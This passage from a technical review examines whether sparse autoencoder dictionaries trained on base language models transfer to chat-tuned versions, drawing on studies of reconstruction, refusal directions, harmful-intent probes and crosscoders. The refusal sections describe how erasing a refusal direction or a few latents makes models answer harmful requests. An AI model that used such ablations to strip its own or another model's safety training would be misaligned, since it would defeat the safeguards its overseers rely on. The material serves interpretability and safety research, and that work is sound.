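| Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Pile | base model | 18 | 97.64% | 59.2% |
| Gemma v1 2B, Pile | chat model | 60 | 99.40% | 79.1% |
| Gemma v1 2B, Pile | base model | 219 | 25.32% | −1,499% |

The two Mistral dictionaries are nearly interchangeable when judged by loss recovered. The researchers took this as a sign that the two models' residual streams are very similar, and suggested that base-model SAEs could often be used unchanged on chat models.

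The variance figures are less encouraging. On the Pile, the base dictionary left 39.1% of the variance unexplained and the chat dictionary 30.8%, so the base dictionary's error was about a quarter larger even though it used 25 more latents per token. The gap in prediction loss was similar, with the base dictionary raising the loss by 0.10 when spliced in and the chat dictionary by 0.08. This gap almost disappears in loss recovered, because that metric divides both increases by 8.67, the increase from zeroing the activation.

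For Qwen, the base dictionary recovered more of the loss but explained 17 percentage points less of the variance. Evidently much of what it missed had little effect on predicting Pile text, but we can't tell from this whether the missing information would matter in a conversation.

Both Mistral dictionaries did worse on the chat model's own responses than on the Pile. The chat dictionary explained 54.4% of the variance in the responses, less than the base dictionary explained on the Pile. Both dictionaries scored above 97% on loss recovered, but this again makes them look better than they are, because splicing in either one roughly tripled Mistral's loss on its own responses, which is normally 0.16.

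### Where the swap failed

The first failure involved the extreme activations that the table leaves out. They came from less than 1% of tokens in every model, mostly the marker that opens a text or line breaks. When the researchers put them back for Mistral's chat model, the base dictionary's mean squared error rose from 1,327 to about 724,000, and the variance it explained fell from 60.9% to 32.2%. About 0.2% of tokens caused these changes. Loss recovered fell only slightly, to 98.38%. Briefly training the dictionary further on chat activations mostly repaired it.

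The base dictionary failed more seriously on Gemma v1 2B. Even without the extreme tokens, its squared error on the chat model was about 16 times the error from always guessing the average activation. The researchers traced this to the weights, which differed far more between the base and chat versions of this model than is usual after fine-tuning.

A second group found the same split in models tuned for particular subjects. In a version of Mistral-7B tuned on mathematics, activations had an average cosine similarity of 0.96 with the base model's activations on the same tokens. A base dictionary explained 58% of their variance, down from 68% on the base model. In a version of Gemma v1 2B tuned on Python code, the average cosine similarity was only 0.67, and the base dictionary failed completely. In a sample of individual latents, the correlation between a latent's activity before and after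 tuning averaged 0.96 for Mistral and 0.39 for Gemma, but about a tenth of the Gemma latents still had correlations above 0.8. Some latents may therefore remain usable even when the dictionary can no longer reconstruct the activations. All of these measurements used pretraining text, so they don't cover the mathematics or code that the models were tuned for.

### Newer models and deeper layers

Gemma 2 did not have the original Gemma's problem. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) released *Gemma Scope*, a large public collection of SAEs for Gemma 2, and tested some of the base-model SAEs on 1,024 responses by the 9-billion-parameter chat model. For comparison, they trained SAEs on the chat model, using pretraining documents wrapped in chat formatting. Both sets increased the prediction loss only a little, the base SAEs slightly more than the chat SAEs. The gap in unexplained variance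 was larger, as it had been for Mistral and Qwen. Rescaling the chat activations to the size of the base model's did not help, so the gap is not just due to a difference in activation size.

Lieberum and colleagues suggested, as an explanation, that fine-tuning mostly reweights old features but also adds some chat-specific ones that have little effect on next-token prediction. A dictionary without these new features would have a higher reconstruction error but nearly the same loss. This was speculation, and they did not look for the features. Even if they are right, the similar loss is only partly reassuring, because a feature that matters only in rare situations would also have little effect on the average prediction.

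Similar loss on two models can also mean that a dictionary is equally poor on both. Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024), in *Applying Sparse Autoencoders to Unlearn Knowledge in Language Models*, spliced a *Gemma Scope* base dictionary into Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. On web text, the dictionary added 0.863 to the base model's loss and 0.886 to the chat model's. They concluded that the dictionary transfers, but an increase of that size means that, on a typical prediction, each model gives the correct next token less than half the probability it gave before.

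Layer depth may also matter. *DLM-Scope* (2026) repeats the swap on Dream-7B, a diffusion language model, which fills in masked words instead of writing from left to right. The base dictionary worked about as well as one fitted on the instruction-tuned version at five of the six layers tested, but their performance differed at the deepest layer. A test at a middle layer, like the one in July 2024, would not have shown this difference.

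### Separating the effect of the text from that of the model

A base dictionary applied to a chat model in conversation faces two changes at once, unfamiliar text and altered weights. Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Drift*, introduced them one at a time. They used six base models and their chat versions, two each from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, at layers about 35%, 55% and 75% of the way through. For each base model and layer, they fitted a TopK SAE with 65,536 latents, 100 of them active per token, to 2 billion tokens of web text and similar material. They then measured unexplained variance in three settings:

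- the base model processing pretraining text
- the base model processing chat transcripts
- the chat model processing chat transcripts

Switching to chat transcripts raised unexplained variance by about 5%, and switching to the chat model added another 2 to 3%. These seem to be percentage points, since the paper adds them to get a total of 7 to 8%. The change of text therefore raised unexplained variance roughly twice as much as the change of model. Qwen2.5 was an exception, with little deterioration in any setting. Galichin and colleagues attribute this to the large amount of conversation in the training data for Qwen's base models, which would make the change from base to chat smaller.

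The base dictionaries did about 9% worse than SAEs fitted to the chat models on chat transcripts. Those SAEs had only a quarter as much data, 0.5 billion tokens, so the gap might have been wider with equal data.

This experiment didn't test the chat model on pretraining text, so it can't fully separate the effects of text and weights. We can't tell whether the new weights worsen reconstruction equally on all text or more on conversations. The July 2024 test did run the chat model on pretraining text, for Mistral. On the Pile, the base dictionary explained 68.1% of the variance in the base model and 60.9% in the chat model. On the chat model's responses, it explained 49.7%. The new weights therefore lowered explained variance by about 7 points, and the new text lowered it by about 11. The setups differ too much to compare the sizes of these effects across experiments, but in both, the new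 text worsened the base dictionary's reconstruction more than the new weights did.

### Are the activations simply alike?

One explanation for all this is that fine-tuning hardly changes the activations, so a dictionary that works on one model has to work on the other. Galichin and colleagues argue that this can't be the whole reason. They ran the same 10 million tokens of pretraining text through each base model and its chat version, and kept only the tokens where the two activations had a cosine below 0.9. This left 13.0% of tokens in the early layers, 17.1% in the middle layers and 12.7% in the late layers (medians across the six models). On those tokens, they computed two ratios:

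explained ratio = ‖chat activation − its reconstruction‖² / ‖chat activation − base activation‖²

intersection ratio = latents active in both models / latents active in at least one

The explained ratio compares the SAE's reconstruction with using the base model's activation as the guess for the chat model's. A dictionary that reproduced everything the two activations share but missed the whole change would score 1. The measured values ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. Since the error along the direction of the change can't exceed the total error, a ratio of 0.3 on a given token means that the reconstruction contains at least 45% of the change (1 − √0.3), and a ratio of 0.7 means at least 16%. The base-model dictionary therefore describes part of what fine-tuning altered, but it could still miss much of the change.

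The intersection ratio ranged from 0.1 to 0.5. With 100 latents active in each model, that is about 18 to 67 shared latents. The dictionary therefore describes the chat model's activation on these tokens largely with different latents. Galichin and colleagues interpret this as feature drift.

Their measurements rule out the simplest explanation, but I think they fall short of establishing drift.

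If fine-tuning had created an entirely new direction, an old dictionary would approximate it with a few weakly related latents, which would also produce an explained ratio below 1 and a low overlap. The overlap also needs a baseline, because two activations from a single model with a cosine below 0.9 might share just as few latents. TopK keeps only the 100 strongest latents, and small changes in the activation can affect which ones it keeps. The same paper's separate study of refusal tests particular latents, so it addresses the question more directly.

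### Following supervised fine-tuning through a fixed dictionary

Several studies from 2026 keep a dictionary fixed while a model undergoes SFT and track how the latents change. The dictionary's source differs between studies and limits what each can show about dictionaries learned from pretraining text.

In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) fine-tuned separate copies of the chat version of Gemma 3 1B on logical inference, school mathematics, refusing harmful requests and calling software tools. The dictionaries came from the public collection described in *Gemma Scope 2*. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) first trained these SAEs on pretraining-like text, then on the chat models' responses to user prompts. Chopra's "base" dictionary had therefore already been trained on chat data, and the experiment concerns a second round of tuning.

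Raw activations before and after tuning had an average cosine similarity of at least 0.96 throughout. The latents changed much more. For logical inference at layer 22 of 26, the cosine similarity between the two sets of latent strengths fell to 0.74 after 400 training examples and to 0.557 after 2,000. At layer 7, it was still 0.874 at the end of training. Chopra concludes that the stable activations hide a large shift in meaning.

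Part of this contrast could come from the measure. Suppose all tokens share a component that makes up 80% of an activation's squared length. If two activations of equal length have a cosine of 0.96 and differ only in the remaining 20%, the cosine between those parts is 0.8. An SAE subtracts an offset before encoding, so its latents mostly reflect the part that varies. Small changes can also switch latents on or off at their thresholds, which widens the gap further. A low latent cosine shows that the dictionary describes the tuned model differently, which isn't necessarily worse. Reconstruction error would settle that, but the study doesn't report it.

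Chopra's latent counts are also weak evidence that safety training disrupts early layers most. Chopra found 30 latents switching on or off at layer 7 and 10 at layer 22, but the method keeps the ten most affected latents for each unusual direction of change. The counts therefore only show that it flagged three such directions at layer 7 and one at layer 22.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) fitted the dictionaries in *SAE as a Crystal Ball* on web text, so these count as pretraining dictionaries, although the activations came from chat models. They tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 817 worked mathematics problems and compared its latents before and after. The 100 latents that changed most, out of 28,672, accounted for 25% of the total change. Setting the most-changed latents to zero quickly lowered the model's accuracy in mathematics, while zeroing random ones did not. This is some evidence that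 a dictionary from web text contains latents relevant to a skill that SFT strengthens. However, random latents are a weak control, because most latents in an SAE are inactive on any given problem and zeroing them changes nothing.

By putting two worked solutions in the prompt, the same researchers could identify, before any tuning, 57 of the 100 latents that would change most. This worked much less well when they trained the model with RL, which has no worked solutions to copy. But for the latents that did change under RL, activity on a subject again correlated strongly with how much the model's score on that subject moved. The old dictionary evidently kept some useful information after RL too.

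*Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) uses the smallest dictionary in this group. The study tracks emergent misalignment, the spread of bad behavior well beyond the narrow task on which a model was tuned. As one baseline, it fits an SAE with 256 latents to base-model activations and applies it at every SFT checkpoint. The activations have at least 3,584 dimensions, so 256 directions cannot span them, and most possible changes would lie largely outside this dictionary. The SAE's performance is therefore weak evidence about the dictionaries in the other studies, which have tens of thousands of latents.

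### What an average can hide

Researchers now often treat transfer as settled. *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) applies *Gemma Scope* base dictionaries directly to the Gemma 2 9B chat model to study safety behavior, citing the earlier reconstruction tests as justification. *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) runs its own test on MedGemma-4B, a model tuned for medicine. A dictionary from the *Gemma Scope 2* collection explained 99.7% of the variance on 100 medical and 100 general prompts, which the study takes as validation.

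Neither kind of evidence shows that a dictionary covers a particular behavior. Suppose a behavior occurs on 1% of tokens, and that on those tokens its direction carries 5% of the variance. If the dictionary misses the direction entirely, and the variance on those tokens is otherwise typical, average unexplained variance rises by

0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005

or a twentieth of a percentage point. The MedGemma study reports its average as 0.9972 ± 0.0005 on medical prompts, so a complete miss would be about as large as the stated margin. The 2 to 3 points that Galichin and colleagues attribute to the chat model's weights would leave room for 40 to 60 such directions, if they did not overlap. This doesn't mean that the directions exist. The increase could equally be a slight blurring of everything, and the average looks the same in both cases.

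Prediction loss has the same weakness. On the Pile, Mistral's base dictionary added 0.02 more loss than its chat dictionary. That difference could be 0.02 on every token, which would hardly matter. It could also be 2.0 on 1% of tokens and zero on the rest, and on that 1% the model would give the correct token about a seventh of the probability it gives with the chat dictionary.

Mistral's extreme activations on rare tokens were so large that they made a mostly adequate dictionary look terrible. Such activations can also make a dictionary look excellent if it reconstructs them well, because they supply most of the variance and ordinary tokens barely affect the score. This may be why some scores, like the 99.7% for MedGemma, are so much higher than others.

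Measuring only the tokens where a behavior occurs would remove the dilution. In the example, unexplained variance on those tokens would rise by 5 percentage points, which is easy to detect. But researchers would still need to show that the missing 5% causes the behavior. Even a perfect reconstruction could also spread that part over many latents with unrelated labels. Both problems are easier when the direction behind a behavior is known, because researchers can then check how much of it the dictionary reproduces and how many latents that takes.

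## Refusal as a test, and dictionaries adapted to new data

Refusal of harmful requests is the best-studied behavior with a known direction. Chat tuning adds it, and researchers can compute the direction that controls it without using a dictionary. They give a chat model harmful and harmless requests, record the activation just before each response begins, and subtract one average from the other:

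r = mean activation on harmful requests − mean activation on harmless requests

Arditi and colleagues found that erasing this refusal direction, r, from a model's activations prevents refusals, while adding it makes the model refuse harmless requests (reviewed by Galichin and colleagues). Researchers can therefore check how much of r a dictionary reproduces, how many latents it needs to do so, and whether the reproduced part still controls refusal.

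### Web text against conversations

In late 2024, interpretability researchers trained two SAEs on activations from the same middle layer of the chat version of Qwen 1.5 0.5B. They used the model's activations on the Pile for one and on LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public set of a million conversations with various chatbots, for the other. Both SAEs had 32,768 latents and trained on 400 million tokens with identical settings. The researchers also wrapped the Pile documents in Qwen's chat formatting, so formatting can't explain the difference between the two SAEs.

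The two SAEs had fairly close average scores. On conversations, the conversation SAE explained 81% of the variance with 57 active latents per token, while the web-text SAE explained 75% with 75 latents.

The gap on refusal was much larger. The researchers computed r from 64 pairs of harmful and harmless requests and ranked each SAE's latents by how much their average activity differed between the two kinds. They then took the top k latents and found the weighted sum of their decoder directions that came closest to r. The web-text SAE needed more than 32 latents to approximate r better than a single latent from the conversation SAE did.

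The latents' labels differed too. In the conversation SAE, the top two latents fired on the formatting tokens at the end of harmful requests, just before a refusal. In the web-text SAE, the top latent often fired at the end of a chatbot's response and the next one fired on line breaks, often in text about chemistry, so someone reading those labels would have little reason to think of refusal.

To test causation, the researchers took the latent closest to r from each SAE and erased its direction from the model while the model responded to 100 harmful requests. Erasing the conversation latent prevented more refusals than erasing the web-text latent, and slightly more than erasing r itself. The researchers measured only refusals and spot-checked some of the answers, so the test doesn't show how useful or coherent the answers were.

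The web-text latent closest to r seems to represent references to harm in general, since it fires on words such as "bomb" and "terrorists". This fits the frequency argument, because the Pile probably has far more text about violence than requests for help with it. An SAE trained only on the users' side of the conversations reproduced r better than the web-text SAE did, with a quarter as much data. The web-text SAE may therefore have lacked examples of harmful requests rather than examples of refusals.

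### Changing the model and the text separately

The same researchers then fitted two more SAEs to Qwen's base model, using the same two texts and the same settings, so that they had one SAE for each combination of model and text. The table shows how well each SAE reconstructs its model's activations on the text it was fitted on.

| Model that supplied the activations | Text | Active latents per token | Variance explained |
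|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Pile | 56 | 79.3% |
| Base | conversations | 54 | 80.1% |
| Chat | Pile | 63 | 80.8% |
| Chat | conversations | 57 | 81.2% |

The four SAEs are almost equally good by these scores, but they differ on refusal. The base-model SAE fitted on conversations reproduced the chat model's refusal direction more closely than the chat-model SAE fitted on the Pile, and its best single latent was also closer to r. For refusal, fitting the SAE on conversations mattered more than using the model that had learned to refuse.

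This is evidence that something close to the refusal direction existed before chat tuning. A base model processing a chat transcript still has to predict the next token, and representing whether a refusal is coming would help it do so. But Qwen may be an unusually favorable case. Galichin and colleagues think the base models of the later Qwen2.5 family were trained on a lot of conversation, and if Qwen 1.5 was too, its base model may have learned much of what refusal involves. The experiment also used one small model and one SAE per combination, although the latents an SAE learns can vary with the random seed.

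### The same test on Gemma

Galichin and colleagues ran a similar test with a larger model and dictionary. They used the base-model SAE for Gemma-2-2B that they had fitted on pretraining text and evaluated in their reconstruction tests. They computed r at a middle layer of the chat model. They then picked the latents whose average activity rose most on harmful requests, once using the chat model's activations and once using the base model's. Finally, they approximated r as closely as possible by combining the decoder directions of the top k latents, allowing only positive weights.

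| Latents used | Cosine with r, latents picked from the chat model | Cosine with r, latents picked from the base model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 4 | 0.26 | 0.05 |
| 8 | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| 16 | 0.37 | 0.27 |
| 32 | 0.44 | 0.31 |
| 64 | 0.51 | 0.34 |

A cosine of 0.51 means that the 64 latents account for 0.51², or 26%, of r's squared length. To judge whether that is a lot, we can compare it with chance. In the model's 2,304 dimensions, the best combination of 64 random directions would typically have a cosine with r of about

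√(64 / 2,304) = 1/6 ≈ 0.17

If the weights must be positive, about half of the random directions would not help, which lowers the figure to about 0.12. The selected latents are therefore clearly related to refusal, but each contributes little. If they were orthogonal and equally useful, each would have a cosine of only about 0.06 with r.

Only 5 of the 64 latents picked from the chat model were also among the 64 picked from the base model. Galichin and colleagues take this as evidence of feature drift, in which tuning makes existing features respond to harmful requests. However, the two models received the requests in different formats, which weakens this evidence. The chat model's activations came from the end of its chat template, while the base model's came from a line break after the plain request. This difference alone could have changed how some latents ranked. A latent outside the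 base model's top 64 may also have been active in that model, but less selectively.

The causal tests worked better than the cosines suggest. With no intervention, the chat model gave safe responses to all 100 harmful requests. When Galichin and colleagues erased the combined direction of the 64 chat-picked latents, only about 10% of responses were safe, about the same as when they erased r itself. Adding the combined direction made the model refuse about half of 100 harmless requests. Erasing the combined direction of the base-picked latents left about 70% of responses to harmful requests safe, and adding it made the model refuse fewer than 5% of harmless requests.

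If an activation lies exactly along r, erasing a direction that has a cosine of 0.51 with r removes only 26% of the activation's component along r. Yet erasing this direction nearly abolished refusal, which suggests that much of r isn't needed for refusal, perhaps because r also reflects the topics that harmful requests tend to share. The comparison with the base-picked latents isn't quite fair, because their combined direction was further from r and so might have had less effect whichever latents it contained. A better control would compare combinations with equal cosines with r.

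### Reused and scattered at once

The Gemma result offers some evidence for both sides of the debate about fine-tuning. The SAE was fitted before chat tuning, and a combination of its latents controls refusal in the tuned model, which suggests that tuning reused what the model already had. But the most active latent accounts for only 1% of r's squared length, and 64 latents leave 74% of it unexplained. Refusal is spread across dozens of latents, which makes it hard to find by reading their labels.

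These conclusions are compatible because they answer different questions. One concerns where the parts of the behavior came from, and the other concerns whether the dictionary shows them as a readable unit. The result doesn't fully settle the first question either. The researchers chose the weights to match r, and a large dictionary can partly approximate even a new direction, so at least three explanations remain possible:

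- tuning combined many existing features
- tuning created a partly new direction that overlaps with old ones
- the base model already had one suitable feature, but web text contained too few examples for the SAE to give it a latent

The Qwen experiment supports the last explanation, since changing only the text gave a base-model SAE a much closer latent. But it used a different, smaller model, and nobody seems to have repeated the full comparison of models and texts on Gemma.

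Some of the scattering may also be correct, because refusal may not be a single concept. Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, applied public base-model SAEs to the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. At each layer they took the ten latents closest to the refusal direction. They then estimated each latent's effect on the first token of the response and kept the 20 with the largest effects across all layers. Reversing the activity of those 20 latents made the models answer harmful requests.

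The important latents fell into two groups, one for harmful content and one for refusing. Suppressing the harm latents also suppressed the refusal latents at a rate of about 50% in both models, compared with 5% in Gemma and 19% in Llama for random latents. The difference between harmful and harmless requests includes both groups, so even an ideal dictionary might need several latents to reproduce r. This result is encouraging for base-model dictionaries, but the method requires knowing r in advance. In the main test, Yeo and colleagues also selected and evaluated the latents on the same prompts.

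In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal and similar responses, including those to dangerous, incomplete and impossible requests. In Gemma 2 9B, the cosines between directions were typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were nearly at right angles. Adding any of these directions raised refusals of harmful and harmless requests in much the same way, though the style of refusal varied. Erasing the safety direction left refusal rates of roughly 30 to 50% on the categories unrelated to safety. In their SAE analysis, they found a core of latents shared by many kinds of refusal and others specific to one kind.

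The 0.51 from the Gemma-2-2B test is about the usual similarity between directions for different kinds of refusal, each of which can cause refusals. A dictionary could therefore be missing most of one particular refusal direction and still contain enough to control the behavior.

### Training an existing dictionary a little further

If the main problem is the text the dictionary was trained on, the obvious remedy is to train it on better text. Training a new dictionary for every fine-tuned model would take a lot of compute, so several groups have tried to adapt existing ones instead.

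Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) made the attempt that took the least compute, in *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models*. They took their SAE for the base version of Mistral-7B and trained it on another 5 million tokens of the chat model's activations. The adapted SAE reconstructed those activations about as well as an SAE trained from scratch on 800 million tokens, and with fewer active latents. It also handled the rare extreme activations that the base SAE had reconstructed badly.

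However, the 5 million tokens were Pile text run through the chat model. The procedure therefore adapted the SAE to the chat model's weights but not to a new kind of text, and text mattered more for refusal in Qwen. Kissane and colleagues did not check whether the updated latents were interpretable. Five million tokens probably also contain too few examples of a rare concept for a latent to adapt to it.

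In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared two ways of making SAEs for the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. They either trained new SAEs from scratch on real chat data or trained their existing chat-model SAEs a little further on it. The existing SAEs had been trained on pretraining text formatted as user prompts, with none of the model's own responses. In some runs the researchers also reset a share of the latents to random values, in case the old ones had become hard to change, and in others they mixed the prompts from their test task into the training data.

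All of these worked about equally well on that task, and better than the original SAEs, provided the data included the model's own responses. The researchers recommend fitting an SAE on pretraining text and then training it briefly on chat data. Further training can change both when a latent fires and the direction it writes, so labels assigned beforehand may no longer be accurate.

### Specialized dictionaries and add-ons

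Researchers can fit a dictionary to a single subject instead of adapting a general one. In *Resurrecting the Salmon*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) did this with 50 million tokens of medical questions and answers, using layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B. At the same number of active latents, their SAEs explained about 15 to 20% more of the variance in medical text than the general *Gemma Scope* SAEs. Some latents represented specific medical concepts, such as infectious mononucleosis.

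They also fitted a linear map to predict each SAE's reconstruction error from the original activation. If an SAE has no latent for a feature, the error will contain that feature, and a linear map can pick it up. The medical SAEs left less of this predictable error than the general ones, which suggests they missed fewer features.

O'Neill and colleagues conclude that SAEs of reasonable size can learn all the features that a domain requires. That goes further than the evidence, because an SAE can have a low average error and still miss a direction. About 94% of their examples also came from one collection of medical entrance exam questions, so part of the gain may reflect the style of those questions rather than medicine as a whole.

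A specialized dictionary gives up coverage of everything else. Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025), in *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting*, tried to avoid that by leaving the old SAE unchanged and training a small second one on its mistakes. If x̂ is the old reconstruction of an activation x, the second SAE still receives x as its input but learns to predict the error

e = x − x̂

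The new reconstruction is x̂ + ê, the old output plus the add-on's prediction. The add-on had 1,024 latents, with about 5 active per token, and no constant offset, so it contributed nothing when none of its latents fired. The table shows results for the base version of Qwen2.5-7B with three add-ons, each trained on a billion tokens. The prediction loss is the model's loss when the reconstruction replaces the original activations.

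| Text | Variance explained, old SAE | Variance explained, with add-on | Prediction loss, old SAE | Prediction loss, with add-on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 57.1% | 71.6% | 0.935 | 0.767 |
| Russian | 45.5% | 72.5% | 4.716 | 2.060 |
| UN debates | 69.3% | 77.4% | 2.464 | 2.279 |

Scores on general English text barely changed. By contrast, training the whole SAE further on UN debates raised explained variance on those debates to 85.0% but lowered it on general text from 71.9% to 51.5%. An SAE retrained heavily on one behavior may therefore become much worse at describing everything else the model does.

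The add-on's advantage over simpler methods was small. Adding 1,024 randomly initialized latents to the old SAE and training only those also reached 77.4% on the debates and kept 71.6% on general text, with slightly more active latents. Freezing the old latents and providing some new ones seems to matter most.

An add-on may also help someone searching for an unknown behavior. Its latents are a short list of what the old dictionary failed to describe, and a person can read 1,024 labels much more easily than hundreds of thousands. The list would also include the old SAE's errors on ordinary features. Koriagin and colleagues only tested new subjects and languages on base models, so their work doesn't show whether an add-on fitted to a tuned model would isolate behaviors such as refusal.

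### From language to images

Image input is a harder test of adaptation because a language model never receives it in pretraining. In *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning*, Naghashyar, Batra and colleagues (2026) studied LLaVA-MORE, which combines Llama 3.1 8B with an image encoder. The encoder turns each picture into 575 vectors that the language model processes like tokens. The team started with SAEs from Llama Scope, a public collection for the base language model, and trained them further on activations from 50,000 picture-question pairs.

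| Starting point | Tokens used for further training | Average unexplained variance |
|---|---|---|
| Language SAE | text only | 0.5% |
| Language SAE | image only | 3.7% |
| Language SAE | both | 3.2% |
| Random weights | both | 5.0% |

The language dictionary was a better starting point than random weights, even though most of the tokens came from images. But it adapted to text much faster and more accurately than to images. In the early layers, training on image tokens also rotated many decoder directions far from their starting points, so the resulting SAE was largely a new dictionary. In later layers, the directions stayed closer to the originals.

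Naghashyar and colleagues classify about 5% of the latents as adapted to vision, but that number depends on the thresholds they chose. To count as adapted, a latent had to respond to images and be in the quarter of latents whose directions turned most during further training. Slightly more than half of all latents responded to images, so if the two properties were unrelated, around 13% would have met both conditions. Latents that responded to images were therefore less likely than others to have turned a lot. A large turn alone doesn't show that a latent has taken on a new role.

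### Can chat data close the gap on harmful intent?

Smith and colleagues made their chat SAEs to detect harmful intent, meaning that a user is asking for help with something harmful. Harmful intent is related to refusal but differs from it, because a request is still harmful when a jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around safety training) gets the model to answer it. They compared SAEs with linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained directly on the activations.

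The training data contained harmful and harmless requests, some with jailbreaks. The harder test used different datasets, unfamiliar jailbreaks, and harmless prompts that contain harmful text, such as a request to repeat a dangerous question in capital letters. The score was the probability that a classifier ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

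Linear probes scored over 0.999 even on the harder test. A single latent from the original SAEs did much worse and couldn't fully separate the training examples. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed about half of the gap with the probes. Combining latents also helped, and about 20 were enough to fit the training data, but combinations still scored distinctly lower than the probes on the harder test. The researchers had expected the latents to do better there, because a classifier that relies on a few meaningful latents should have fewer chances to pick up accidental patterns.

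When Smith and colleagues trained a probe on the SAE's full reconstruction, it scored 0.048 lower on the harder test than a probe trained on the original activations. With the chat-trained SAE, it scored 0.039 lower. The reconstruction therefore kept most of the information about harmful intent, and chat data recovered only a little of what was missing. Chat data helped more by gathering more of the information into single latents.

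Researchers disagree about how much this counts against SAEs. In a discussion of the results, the interpretability researcher Sam Marks argued that they don't test whether an SAE decomposes activations well. Even a perfect dictionary of the model's concepts might not produce classifiers that generalize better, he argued, because the researchers' idea of harmful intent may depend on many of those concepts. Neel Nanda, who co-wrote the study, replied that detecting harmful intent is a task people care about. He would have accepted an SAE slightly worse than a probe, but he took the large gap as a sign that the SAE had failed to find the right concepts.

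Both points seem right for different purposes. A linear probe can learn any direction in the activations, so it has an advantage whenever someone has good labels, and the comparison can't show whether "harmful intent" is a natural unit for the model. But an investigator who hopes to notice harmful intent in a dictionary needs a latent that tracks it, so a missing latent is a problem whatever the reason.

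Unexpectedly, one of the SAE latents that best separated harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks. It separated them well because only the harmless dataset contained questions. The researchers corrected this difference before making the comparison, and the correction also helped the probes. However, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) reports that simple baselines could find such accidental patterns about as well as SAEs could.

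### When the search misses a good latent

A single latent can also look poor because researchers selected the wrong one. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) looked for latents that indicate whether a question is answerable from the information given. They used the original *Gemma Scope* SAEs for the chat version of Gemma 2, each with 131,000 latents. They picked the best latents on 2,000 examples from SQuAD, a set of questions about short passages, and then tested the same latents on other kinds of questions.

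On SQuAD, the best latents were right about 80% of the time, compared with about 90% for linear probes. Both were inconsistent on other data. Several latents and the probe did well on equations with missing variables, but the probe did badly on questions about whether the model recognized a celebrity. Heindrich and colleagues report that the latents' performance across the datasets ranged from almost random to better than the probes. Combining several latents improved accuracy on SQuAD but not on the other datasets.

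At an earlier layer, searching directly on the equations, the celebrities and a set of yes-or-no questions produced good latents for those datasets, different from the ones selected using SQuAD. The dictionary therefore contained useful latents, but the usual selection method failed to find ones that generalized. Either the model has separate features for different kinds of unanswerable question, or the SAE has split one general feature into pieces.

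Answerability may not be a behavior that chat tuning adds, so the study provides little evidence about what tuning changed. But it does affect how we should interpret failures on refusal or deception. If a latent selected on one set of examples fails on another, the dictionary may still contain a latent that works on both. To find it, though, researchers would need examples like those in the second set, which they won't have for a behavior they don't know about.

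### What current public collections use

The makers of public SAE collections have begun to act on these results. Every SAE fitted to a base model in Gemma Scope 2 now has a version trained further for the chat model, according to Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*. Unlike the chat versions in the first *Gemma Scope*, these were trained on the chat models' responses to user prompts. The collection covers every layer of the Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters (*Gemma Scope 2 Technical Paper*, 2025).

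Finding a behavior with Gemma Scope 2's chat SAEs does not show that a pretraining dictionary would also have found it. To show that, researchers would need to repeat the search with the base-model SAE for the same layer. Comparing the chat SAEs with those from the first *Gemma Scope* would not isolate the effect of chat data, because the underlying models are different and Google DeepMind (2025) also switched to Matryoshka training, which should improve individual latents by itself.

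Other collections, including Llama Scope, which Yeo and colleagues used in their refusal study, still consist of SAEs for base models. Even a chat dictionary may lack latents for behavior that is rare in ordinary conversations, such as a model misusing its tools halfway through a long task.

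## Dictionaries fitted to both models: what supervised tuning and reinforcement learning add

Researchers can fit a single dictionary to the models from before and after tuning, instead of adapting an old one, and look for latents that only the tuned model uses. This is called model diffing, and Anthropic likens it to the "diff" tools that show programmers which lines of a program changed. The usual method is the crosscoder, which Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in 2024. Crosscoders have found few new latents after chat tuning and fewer still after reinforcement learning, but the counts depend heavily on how the crosscoder enforces sparsity and on the text used to fit it.

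### How a crosscoder works

Researchers run the same text through the base model and the chat model, and record both activations at the same layer and token. Call them h₁ for the base model and h₂ for the chat model. An encoder combines the two into one set of latent strengths:

f = ReLU(E₁h₁ + E₂h₂ + c)

Each model then has its own decoder, which turns the same strengths into a reconstruction of that model's activation:

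ĥ₁ = D₁f + b₁

ĥ₂ = D₂f + b₂

A latent therefore has one strength on each token but two directions, one per model. In the original version, training minimizes the two reconstruction errors plus a sparsity penalty. For a latent with strength f, the penalty is

λf(B + C)

where B is the length of its direction in the base model's decoder and C is the length in the chat model's. If a latent only helps to reconstruct the chat model's activations, training should shrink B toward zero. Lindsey and colleagues used this to sort latents with the ratio

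norm ratio = ½ × [1 + (C − B) / max(B, C)]

The ratio is 1 if only the chat model uses the latent, 0.5 if the two directions are equally long, and 0 if only the base model uses it. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) calls a latent "chat-only" when its ratio is at least 0.9, which means its base direction is at most a fifth as long as its chat direction.

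### Old concepts that look new

Minder and colleagues found two ways in which the sparsity penalty can produce a ratio near 1 for a concept that both models have, so that ratio alone doesn't show that chat tuning created a feature.

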